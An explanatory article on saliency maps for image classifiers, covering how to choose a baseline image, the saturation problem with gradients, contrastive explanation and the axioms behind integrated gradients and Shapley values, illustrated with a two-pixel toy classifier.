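# The saliency problem for image classifiers: choosing a baseline image and finding the features that cause a classification

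## The classifier, the saliency map and the image used for comparison

The saliency problem is the task of finding the features of an image that caused a classifier to label it as it did. Most methods compare the image (the target) with a second image (the baseline) that should show nothing of what produced the label, and look for the pixels that account for the difference between the classifier's two results. For example, the target might be a photograph of a bee and the baseline a plain black rectangle. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) stated the task under this name in *Ablation Path Saliency*, but researchers had already worked on it for about a decade, mostly under the name of attribution.

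Interest in saliency maps is partly practical, because a classifier can get the right label from an object's surroundings instead of the object itself, and its accuracy alone will not reveal that. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also gives a medical example, in which a network grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from a photograph of the retina. A map of the pixels that led to the grade could help a doctor judge when to rely on it.

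### What a classifier computes

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue brightness value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. An image classifier takes this list and outputs one number for each class it can recognise. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied a classifier typical of its time, with eight layers, which they had trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The early layers slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each place. The network then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative responses with zero. The last layer converts the output of the layer before it into 1,000 probabilities that add up to 1.

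Training adjusts the filters until the probabilities fit the labels of the training photographs as closely as possible. Nobody specifies what a dog looks like, and the resulting classifier is hard to interpret. Bau (2024) explains in *Salience Maps* that this is because the computation is long and its inputs are single pixels, which mean little on their own, whereas a simple medical model might start from age and heart rate.

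Explaining one label requires only one of the classifier's output numbers, the class score F. For a target x, F(x) is the number the classifier returns for that class. This is usually the probability, though some papers use the raw score from just before the conversion into probabilities. The choice can matter because a probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall, so a pixel can raise the probability of "dog" merely by counting against "cat". *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score for this reason when generating pictures typical of a class.

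With 150,528 inputs, nobody can check a calculation by hand. A toy classifier with two grey pixels is easier. Each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the class score is

F = right × (1 − left).

The score is high when the left pixel is dark and the right pixel is bright, so we can think of the toy classifier as detecting a step from dark to bright. Its target is the image (0, 1), where the left pixel is 0 and the right pixel is 1.

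| Image (left, right) | Calculation | F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1), the target | 1 × (1 − 0) | 1 |
| (0, 0), all black | 0 × (1 − 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1), all white | 1 × (1 − 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0), the target reversed | 0 × (1 − 1) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5), all grey | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.25 |
| (0.2, 0.9), a weaker step | 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) | 0.72 |

Because the formula multiplies, the score is zero unless the left pixel is at least somewhat dark and the right pixel is at least somewhat bright. The all-grey image scores 0.25 although it contains no step, so even this tiny classifier gives some blank images a score above zero.

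### Saliency maps and the grey square

An attribution assigns each pixel a number that is positive if the pixel raised the class score and negative if it lowered the score. The further the number is from zero, the more the pixel influenced the score. A saliency map displays these numbers in the same layout as the original image, so a viewer can see where the important pixels are.

Drawing a saliency map requires combining each pixel's three attributions, one for each colour value, into a single number. Simonyan and colleagues kept whichever of the three was largest in absolute value. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) summed the three, took the absolute value of the sum, and capped the highest one per cent of values so that a few extreme pixels would not make the rest hard to see. Because taking the absolute value discards the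 sign, a bright spot on such a map can mark evidence either for or against the class.

The most direct way to make a saliency map is to cover part of the image and measure how the classifier's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label changed to "tennis ball" when the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the classifier depended most on the wheel. These maps are easy to understand, and they supported the view that the classifier was locating objects and not just using the surrounding scene. But they are slow to make because each position of the square needs a separate run of the network. Bau puts the total at hundreds of runs for a single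 image.

### The gradient

Using the gradient to produce a map takes much less computation. For each pixel, the gradient gives the slope of the class score F, which is how fast F changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter and the others stay the same. In the two-pixel classifier, we can find the slopes by slightly changing one pixel of the target at a time. Darkening the right pixel from 1 to 0.99 lowers the score from 1 to 0.99, so its slope is +1. Brightening the left pixel from 0 to 0.01 also lowers the score to 0.99, so its slope is −1. For this target, the gradient correctly shows that both pixels matter equally, in opposite directions.

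Simonyan and colleagues started from the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In such a classifier, the size of a weight shows how important its pixel is, and the weights are also the gradient. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but very close to a given image it behaves almost as if it did, and the gradient at that image gives those weights. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradient for all pixels in one backward pass.

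The maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with a network trained only on labels. Their error was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but the group's own 2012 entry, which was trained on boxes, had an error of 50.0%.

### Saturation

A slope describes what happens right next to the image and nothing further off. Sundararajan and colleagues show in their 2017 paper how badly this can go wrong, with a network that has a single input:

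F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

At a baseline of x = 0, the score 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 0. It rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and to 1 at x = 1. Above x = 1, 1 − x is negative, so the ReLU returns 0 and the score stays at 1. If the input to explain is x = 2, the score has therefore risen from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Only x changed, so x is responsible for the whole increase. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and a saliency map made from it would leave x blank. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common refinement, does not help because 2 × 0 is also 0.

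This flattening is called saturation, and it can also make the grey-square test miss important features. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a network whose score reaches its maximum once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient for each is 0. Setting either input to 0 doesn't change the score, because the other still brings the sum to 1. The score falls only if both are lowered, so a test that covers one input at a time would find neither important.

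Real classifiers saturate as well. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) tested GoogLeNet, a 22-layer ImageNet classifier, on thirty random photographs. They raised the brightness of each photograph from black to full and tracked the score of its top class. The score levelled off for all thirty images, and for most of them by a fifth of full brightness. The raw scores flattened too, so the final conversion into probabilities cannot fully explain the plateau. The researchers suspected that the gradients of important features flatten late in training, once the network has learned those features well. If so, training a better classifier will not solve the problem. Sturmfels and colleagues later plotted the same early rise and long plateau for Inception V4, a stronger network, and Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, still list saturation as a difficulty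 that a new method has to address.

One of the 2016 examples shows how saturation affects a saliency map. GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To check whether the network was using those regions, Sundararajan and colleagues blackened them and ran the picture again. The score rose slightly, to 0.9966, and they concluded that the regions were irrelevant and the gradient misleading. They were probably right, but the test is not conclusive. In the two-input network above, removing one input also leaves the score unchanged, even though that input is relevant. The blackened regions could have been redundant in the same way, with the camera alone being enough for the label. The test also relies on blackening a region being equivalent to removing it.

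Sagemüller and Verdier also say gradient maps look speckled because the score is roughly constant around any particular image, which makes the map very noisy.

### The saliency problem

The way out is to compare the target with something far enough away for the score to be different. Sagemüller and Verdier start from this comparison. The baseline, they write, should be neutral at least in the sense of not displaying any of what causes the target's classification. The saliency problem is then to find the features of the target that cause the classifier to treat it differently from the baseline. With x for the target and x' for the baseline (their own symbols are x₀ and x₁), the method they build on this assumes

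F(x) ≈ 1 and F(x') ≈ 0.

The classifier gives the class a probability near 1 at the target and near 0 at the baseline, which leaves a gap of nearly 1 to explain. The gap can be smaller for real photographs. In Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a well-known network labels a photograph of a dog "greyhound" with a probability of only 35%. It still makes sense to ask which features caused that classification.

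In the two-pixel classifier, the target meets the first condition exactly. An all-black image, an all-white image and the reversed target all meet the second. The two conditions on the score therefore don't determine which baseline to use. That choice has to depend on the requirement that the baseline be neutral, and people disagree about what "neutral" means.

Five years earlier, Sundararajan and colleagues gave a more formal definition of a closely related task. Let F be a function that maps an input of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), to a score between 0 and 1. An attribution of the prediction at x relative to a baseline x' is a list of n numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). The baseline is part of the definition, so an attribution for x alone is incomplete.

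The two formulations are similar, but the 2017 definition requires a number for every pixel. Sagemüller and Verdier's saliency problem is about features, so a list of the pixels that matter, or a region of the image, could answer it. The definition also uses "contribution" where they use "cause", which is a stronger word. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an attribution splits up a single prediction and describes causes only under further assumptions that researchers seldom state. Neither formulation specifies how to split up the prediction. "Contribution" has no meaning in the definition until someone adds rules for it, and Sagemüller and Verdier see no clear consensus on what saliency should be.

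Sarpong and Commey find that every method that divides a score into a sum of contributions needs a reference point, whether or not its makers mention one. For example, Shrikumar and colleagues point out that multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how the score would change if every input went to zero. Someone who uses this method has chosen an all-zero baseline, perhaps without noticing, since the calculation seems to involve only the target.

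The grey square that Zeiler and Fergus used in 2013 was already a small baseline, since it replaced one patch of the picture with grey, though they did not describe it that way. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues introduced a "reference input" in the first version of their method DeepLIFT, in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), and used an input of all zeros for small photographs. Their 2017 version left the choice to the user and suggested asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" By then Sundararajan and colleagues had chosen the black image for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from baseline to target. Bau considers integrated gradients probably the most widespread method of its kind. In 2022 Sagemüller and Verdier generalised that path to ablation paths, which gradually replace the target with the baseline, some regions sooner than others. *Scaling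 Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) still describes the black image as the typical baseline for image classification. But *Back to the Baseline* (2025), by Picard, Boissin and colleagues, found that changing the baseline can change which attribution method does best in a standard test. Martino and Tschiatschek no longer choose a baseline image at all. Their method alters the target step by step, aiming for an image to which the classifier assigns every class the same probability.

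## Why explaining a classification means explaining a difference

It may seem odd to explain the label on a photograph of a bee by bringing in a black rectangle. The case for doing so runs roughly as follows:

1. Asking what caused something means asking why it happened rather than something else.
2. A trained classifier is a fixed function of its pixels, so when two images get different scores, the difference comes from pixels in which the images differ.
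3. If the baseline shows nothing of the cause and scores near zero, the difference in score is practically the whole score of the target.

If these claims hold, the explanation lies in the features that differ between the target and the baseline. The claim about fixed functions is close to a mathematical truth, but the claims about causes and the whole score need qualification, and the conclusion is weaker than it first looks.

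### Causes and contrasts

The idea that causal questions involve a contrast comes from philosophy. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. But not every cause of an event explains it. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton points out that a fire needs both a spark and oxygen, yet normally only the spark explains it. His reason is that people who ask about an event often have a particular alternative in mind, which he calls the foil, and a different foil can call for a different answer. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years. The government's failure to build up food reserves may be needed to explain why the famine struck India rather than other countries.

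Under Lipton's difference condition, we explain why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that has no counterpart among the events that led to Q not happening. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not, that difference explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis, but it doesn't explain why he developed it and Jones did not.

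Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought this work to the attention of AI researchers. It concludes that people want to know why P happened instead of Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. Miller's running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods by a few simple features. In his table, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, so neither feature can explain why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly". The stinger and the wings can explain it, because only the bee has a stinger, and it has four wings while the fly has two. If the alternative is "spider", the number of legs also helps explain the choice. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on Miller's survey when it interprets attributions as contrastive statements.

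Miller also describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they watched two balls collide. The participants' eyes followed the path a ball would have taken without the collision. This comparison differs slightly from Lipton's because it removes a cause, while Lipton's foil is an alternative outcome. Miller distinguishes the two, and Sundararajan and colleagues rely on the removed cause to justify their baseline. They write that anyone who blames a cause implicitly compares the outcome with what happens in the absence of that cause, and the baseline models that absence. A baseline image must both lack the cause and produce a different outcome.

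### Explaining a label without a contrast

Some philosophers deny that explanation needs a contrast. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2017) reviews the dispute. One example on the contrastive side is the bank robber Willy Sutton, who told a priest that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. The priest's question had seemed complete, but the answer showed that it could be read in two ways. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, while the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading a good life.

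The critics reply that a plain question can still make sense. Someone who sees copper burn green may want to know why it is green without wondering why it isn't red. We could rephrase this as "why green rather than not green?", but the extra words add nothing, and Ruben, one of the critics, calls them "just a tedious pleonasm". Several critics also hold that explaining why P happened rather than Q involves explaining P, which would make the plain explanation more basic. Miller reports a milder objection from Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people ask plain questions out of curiosity and contrastive ones when something surprises them.

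Gijsbers discusses a reply by Lipton, who went to see *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also playing. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out. So a contrast can be easier to explain than the plain fact. Gijsbers concludes that contrastive explanations are fragments of a full explanation, which would include everything that made a difference to the event. In practice nobody can give the full explanation, because nobody knows an event's entire causal history.

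Classifiers are unusual in that someone with access to the network can write out everything that produced the score. For the two-pixel classifier, F = right × (1 − left), the full calculation is even a good explanation: the target (0, 1) scores 1 because 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. This explanation uses no baseline, so it is not strictly true that explaining a classification requires a contrast.

For a network with 150,528 inputs, though, the same account would involve many millions of multiplications and wouldn't help the person who asked understand the classification. Lipton makes a similar point about a car that belches black smoke. A complete derivation of the smoke from the laws of physics would include many things the car also needs to run, and removing one of them might only stop the engine. It would be more useful for a mechanic to know how this car differs from one that runs normally. Likewise,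 we explain a classification through a difference because a person can't use the full account, even though it exists.

### From another outcome to another image

The question "why bee rather than not bee?" is about one photograph, so we still need a reason to compare it with a second image. Lipton suggests that when we compare Smith with Jones, we would really like to compare Smith with himself as he would have been without paresis. Nobody can observe that, so we use Jones as a substitute.

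With a classifier, we can run the comparison we originally wanted, because the same network can process any image with its weights unchanged. The comparison has to involve a different image. The network always gives the same image the same score, so the "bee" score can be lower only if at least one pixel changes.

Let D be the set of pixels in which the target x and the baseline x' differ. Changing every pixel in D from its baseline value to its target value turns x' into x, and the score goes from F(x') to F(x). Since no other pixel changes, the whole difference F(x) − F(x') comes from changing the pixels in D. This is true however complicated the network is, as long as it has no random element.

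Sundararajan and colleagues made the simplest case a requirement for attribution methods, called Sensitivity(a). If the target and baseline differ in only one feature but get different scores, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. The gradient violates this requirement in their saturated network, where it assigns zero to the only input.

A specific baseline also makes the question definite. Lipton observes that it is often hopeless to ask what would have been different earlier if an event had not happened. If the winner of a race had lost, he might have trained less, or a rival might have trained more. Naming a foil helps because it holds fixed whatever the two cases share. Similarly, our two-pixel target could lose its score if the right pixel were darker, the left one brighter, or both, and the baseline specifies which of these changes we are asking about.

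But the explanation also leaves out whatever the two cases have in common, including the network. In an imaginary dialogue by Miller, a user asks the arthropod program how it knows that spiders have eight legs. It replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labeled "spider". Those labels are a cause of the classification, but comparing two images can't reveal this, because both scores come from the same trained network.

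### When the difference is the whole score

So far we have explained F(x) − F(x'), but someone who asks about a label usually cares about F(x). Sundararajan and colleagues address this by recommending a baseline with a score near zero, and they report that the black image meets this condition for image models. If F(x') ≈ 0, then F(x) − F(x') ≈ F(x), so we can ignore the baseline and treat the attributions as dividing up the target's score.

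A blank image can score above zero. In the two-pixel classifier, the all-grey image scores 0.25, so a comparison with it explains only 0.75 of the target's score of 1. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) gave a completely black image to DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them, and it still produced boxes and class scores. They keep the black image as the baseline and measure from whatever output it produces. They compare this to measuring a car's speed, which has no meaning without a reference point, though we usually take the road for granted. Their approach is sensible, but it explains a difference in scores rather than the whole score. The analogy also doesn't show that the baseline should be black. Cui and Fan argue that the implicit baseline for a pixel is 0, but 0 stands for black only by convention.

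Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal, as well as have a score near zero. They point out that someone could make a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of, for example, a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. Attributions relative to that picture could then reflect artefacts of the altered baseline.

### Features that both images share

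A more serious problem arises even with a black baseline. The two-pixel target (0, 1) scores 1 more than the all-black image (0, 0), and this difference equals the target's whole score. Only the right pixel differs, so it must get all the credit. But the classifier also requires the left pixel to be dark. Anyone who ignored the baseline and treated the attributions as shares of the target's own score would wrongly conclude that the left pixel contributed nothing.

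One could reply, using Lipton's distinction, that the dark left pixel is like the syphilis that Smith and Jones both had. It is a cause of the outcome but doesn't explain this contrast. That seems right, but the user probably wanted to know what the classifier depends on, and a saliency map made with this baseline leaves out half of it. Dark objects in real photographs raise the same difficulty.

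A stricter reply is that the black image was the wrong baseline. The dark left pixel is part of the cause, so the all-black image fails Sagemüller and Verdier's requirement of neutrality even though its score is zero. The all-white image (1, 1) also fails because it shares the bright right pixel. The reversed image (1, 0) contains neither part of the cause, so it passes and the objection no longer applies. However, this requirement is hard to apply to a real classifier. To be sure that a baseline shows nothing of the cause, we would already have to know the cause, which is what the comparison was meant to find.

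### Two baselines, two answers

The same target therefore gets a different explanation from each baseline, although all three baselines below score 0.

| Baseline (left, right) | Pixels that differ from the target | What separates the target from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0), all black | Right | The right pixel is bright |
| (1, 1), all white | Left | The left pixel is dark |
| (1, 0), reversed | Both | The left pixel is dark and the right one bright |

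Each of these answers is valid, but for a different question. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, think the person asking should choose the question deliberately. Taly had co-invented integrated gradients, which called for a neutral baseline, but two years later he and Merrick preferred to allow any baseline and interpret the result relative to it. For example, if grading software gives a student's work a B+, they suggest comparing it with the submissions that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all submissions.

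One test of the idea used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default on a loan. The model gave one high-income applicant a score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. Compared with all applications, whose average score was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. Compared with only the accepted applications, which averaged 0.05, the same three features had attributions of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. These attributions are small, but the margins of error were below 0.001. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons. A rejected applicant who saw only the first comparison would wrongly conclude that income and credit score had played no part.

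Some baselines are more useful than others. Merrick and Taly also used comparison cases with randomly drawn values to explain why a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year gave one person a low score. Nearly all the attribution went to capital gains, although this person had none and neither did over 90% of the people in the data. Random values are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every comparison case had capital gains. The attribution was correct for that comparison, but hardly anyone would want to compare this person with such a group.

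Averaging over many baselines can hide an important feature. In one model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with individual baselines. Its average attribution was only about 3 rentals, because positive and negative values had mostly cancelled out.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour, and used the equations to calculate what different kinds of explanation should show. They found that the families of methods measure different things, rather than approximating one true explanation. A network with three inputs is much simpler than an image classifier, but the result is a reason to doubt that when two saliency maps disagree,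 one must be wrong.

### More than one difference

Once we have chosen a baseline, the argument only limits the explanation to the pixels that differ from it. A black baseline excludes very few pixels, because almost all the 50,176 pixels in a typical 224 by 224 photograph differ from black, whether they show the bee, the flower or the sky. Lipton admits that his account has the same gap. He writes that real cases seldom differ in just one causally relevant way, and that a fuller account would have to cover differences that work together and differences that work against each other.

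He also held, in a passage Miller quotes, that a contrastive question makes sense only when the fact and the foil have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. By that standard, a black rectangle is a poor foil for a photograph. A near-copy of the photograph would be better, but it is more likely to share part of the cause. A baseline should therefore be similar to the photograph without sharing the cause, and the argument for using a baseline doesn't establish how to balance these two demands.

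The reversed baseline (1, 0) shares no cause with the two-pixel target (0, 1), but it leaves two differences to explain. Darkening only the left pixel gives (0, 0), and brightening only the right pixel gives (1, 1), both of which score 0. The score rises to 1 only when both pixels change, so the pair is responsible for the whole difference in score, but we don't know how much of it to credit to each pixel.

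## Dividing the difference in score among the pixels

We can divide the difference in score by changing the baseline into the target one pixel at a time and giving each pixel the change in score that it produces. With the reversed baseline (1, 0), the result depends on the order, because the pixel we change last gets the whole difference. Nothing in the classifier makes one order better than the other.

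Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this problem by changing all the pixels at the same time, in very small steps. Over a small enough step, the gradient accurately predicts how much each pixel adds to the score, and we can add up these small contributions.

### Following a straight path

The method needs a target x, a baseline x' and a classifier whose gradient we can compute. It works as follows:

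1. Move from the baseline to the target in a straight line. A fraction α of the way along, the image is x' + α(x − x'). With a black baseline, this is just the photograph at a fraction α of its full brightness.
2. At each point on the line, compute the gradient of the class score.
3. For each pixel, average its slope over the whole line.
4. Multiply that average by the distance the pixel has moved, xᵢ − x'ᵢ.

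As a formula, the attribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x')) dα

where ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of the score for pixel i, and the integral is the average of that slope as α runs from 0 to 1.

For the two-pixel classifier F = right × (1 − left), suppose the baseline is black, (0, 0), and the target is (0, 1). The left pixel is 0 in both images, so its attribution is 0. The right pixel changes from 0 to 1. The slope of F with respect to it is 1 − left, which equals 1 all along the path, so its attribution is 1.

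With the reversed baseline, both pixels change, and the image at α is (1 − α, α). The right pixel's slope is 1 − left = α, which averages 0.5, and the pixel changes by +1. The left pixel's slope is −right = −α, which averages −0.5, and the pixel changes by −1. Multiplying each average slope by the pixel's change gives 0.5 for both pixels. The same calculation for the white and grey baselines completes the table.

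| Baseline (left, right) | Left pixel | Right pixel | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0), all black | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1), all white | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0), reversed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5), all grey | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The method also works for the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose gradient at x = 2 is 0. From x = 0 to x = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the score.

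A computer cannot visit every point on the line, so in practice it takes m equally spaced points and averages the slopes there:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + (k/m)(x − x')), for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5%, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to roughly F(x) − F(x') and increasing the number of steps, m, if they don't. In the two-pixel classifier with the reversed baseline, the attributions should add up to 1. They add up to 2 with one step, 1.05 with twenty and 1.01 with a hundred.

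### Why the attributions add up

That check works because of completeness, the property that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x'). Sarpong and Commey set out the short proof. Let g(α) be the score a fraction α of the way along the path, so that g(0) = F(x') and g(1) = F(x). When α increases slightly, every pixel moves at its own constant speed, xᵢ − x'ᵢ. By the chain rule, the score changes at the rate

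g'(α) = Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ × (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)

with the slopes measured at that point on the path. The fundamental theorem of calculus says that adding up a function's rate of change over an interval gives its total change. So

F(x) − F(x') = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g'(α) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ

where the last step integrates each pixel's term separately. For the reversed baseline, g(α) = α² and g'(α) = 2α, and each pixel supplies half of that rate.

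The proof needs the gradient to exist at almost every point on the path. ReLU networks have kinks where it doesn't exist, but a path normally crosses them only at isolated points. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give an exception in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. If the score is the larger of two inputs and both rise together from 0 to 1, the whole path lies on the kink where the inputs are equal, so integrated gradients is undefined.

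Completeness puts attributions in the same units as the score, so an attribution of 0.2 means that the pixel accounts for a rise of 0.2 in the score along this path. In the photograph of a retina that Sundararajan and colleagues examined, the edges of the lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones, which suggested that the network was responding to the boundary of a lesion.

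Adding up to the right total is a weak test of whether the individual numbers are right. Cui and Fan propose judging an explanation by how close its total comes to the difference in score, which they regard as more objective than removing pixels or comparing the map with human judgement. This is a good check on the arithmetic, but in the two-pixel example the divisions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (100, −99) all have an error of zero.

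### Axioms for a fair division

To narrow down the possible divisions, Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms, meaning properties that any acceptable method should have. They had first looked for an experimental test. Every test they could think of failed to distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved classifier or from the effects of altering the image. Besides completeness, they used these axioms:

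- Sensitivity has two parts. The first is the earlier requirement that a pixel must get some credit if it alone differs and the scores differ. The second is that a pixel that never affects the score must have an attribution of zero.
- Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however differently their builders constructed them.
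- Linearity requires that if a network's score is a weighted sum of two other networks' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry applies when swapping two pixels never changes the score. If the two pixels also have equal values in the target and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions.

These requirements exclude several popular methods, including the plain gradient and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT avoids saturation by comparing each neuron's activity with its activity for the baseline, but it then combines these differences layer by layer as if they were gradients. The chain rule doesn't hold for differences, so DeepLIFT can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function.

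Integrated gradients satisfies all the axioms, but so do some other methods. The proof of completeness doesn't require a straight path, so we could add up the gradients along any other continuous path from x' to x. Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. In 2017 they argued that integrated gradients was the right choice in two steps, both of which turned out to need correction: only path methods satisfy the main axioms, and among them only the straight path preserves symmetry.

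For the first stage, they relied on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a joint project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. Friedman assumed that costs never fall when someone demands more, and that nobody's share is negative. A class score can fall as pixels approach their target values, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Allowing this also admits paths that double back, for example by brightening a pixel too far and then darkening it again. These paths satisfy the axioms in the claim, but they can give a pixel a negative attribution even when moving any pixel towards its target value never lowers the score.

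Lundstrom and colleagues ruled this out by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if moving pixels from the baseline towards the target never lowers the score. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom, completeness, linearity and the second part of sensitivity are exactly the path methods whose paths never double back, and averages of those methods. They extended the result to networks with ReLUs, under some technical conditions.

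The second stage failed because symmetry is a weak requirement. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that a path satisfies it if the path is straight whenever two pixels have matching values, whatever its shape otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fixed this by adding affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when the units of an input change, as in converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The path must then have the same shape for every target and baseline, apart from stretching. Among single paths that never double back, only the straight line satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

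In the two-pixel classifier, the pixels have opposite roles, so the symmetry axiom doesn't apply directly. But we can measure the left pixel by its darkness instead of its brightness, which is only a change of units. The score is then right × darkness, the reversed baseline is (0, 0) and the target is (1, 1). The two inputs are now interchangeable, so their attributions are equal by symmetry, and each is 0.5 by completeness.

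This is a good argument for the straight line if we want a single path and accept the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also derive integrated gradients from other sets of axioms, but they doubt that any one attribution method is best. In cost sharing, no method can have every desirable property.

### Shapley values

The main alternative to the straight path is to average over many paths. Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the joint winnings of a game among its players. Applied to pixels, the method switches them from baseline to target one at a time, records how much the score changes at each switch, and averages the results over every possible order. Two pixels have two possible orders. For the reversed baseline, each pixel gets 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so each averages 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients. The two methods agree for every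 baseline in the two-pixel classifier only because its formula is simple.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the methods disagree. Let the score be min(a, b), the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and target (1, 3). The score rises from 0 to 1. On the straight path the inputs are α and 3α, so a is always smaller. A slight increase in a raises the score, while a slight increase in b has no effect. Integrated gradients therefore attributes the whole increase to a and none to b.

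The Shapley value averages each input's credit over the two orders in which we can switch them. If we switch a first, the inputs become (1, 0) and the score stays at 0. Switching b then raises the score to 1, so b gets all the credit. If we switch b first, the inputs become (0, 3), the score again stays at 0, and a gets all the credit. The average is ½ for each input.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. One argument for theirs is that a limits the score at every point along the way. But if we put b back to its baseline value of 0, the score drops to 0, so the target's score did depend on b being different from the baseline. A map that leaves b blank therefore misses a feature that separates the target from the baseline. On this example, the Shapley value seems closer to solving the saliency problem.

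Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example that favours integrated gradients. The score is a¹⁰⁰ × b, and both inputs rise from 0 to 2. The Shapley value again splits the credit equally, because the score is zero if either input stays at 0. Integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the credit to a, which appears in the product a hundred times. They consider this fairer and call the equal split naive. They are right if credit should reflect how strongly the score responds to each input, but both inputs are equally necessary for a nonzero score.

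To use Shapley values at all, we have to say what score the classifier would give when some pixels are absent. One could average over the values those pixels have in other photographs, or only in photographs that match the remaining pixels, and the results can differ. Martino and Tschiatschek credit Sundararajan and Najmi, in a 2020 paper on the many versions of the Shapley value, with proposing Baseline Shapley as a principled alternative. It gives every absent pixel its value from one fixed baseline image. Let S be a set of present pixels and v(S) the score of the image that takes the pixels in S from the target and all others from the baseline. In the form that Sarpong and Commey give, with d pixels in total, the attribution of pixel i is

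φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the pixels in S come before pixel i. The second is the change in score when pixel i joins S. The attributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x'), so Baseline Shapley is complete and depends on the baseline, like integrated gradients.

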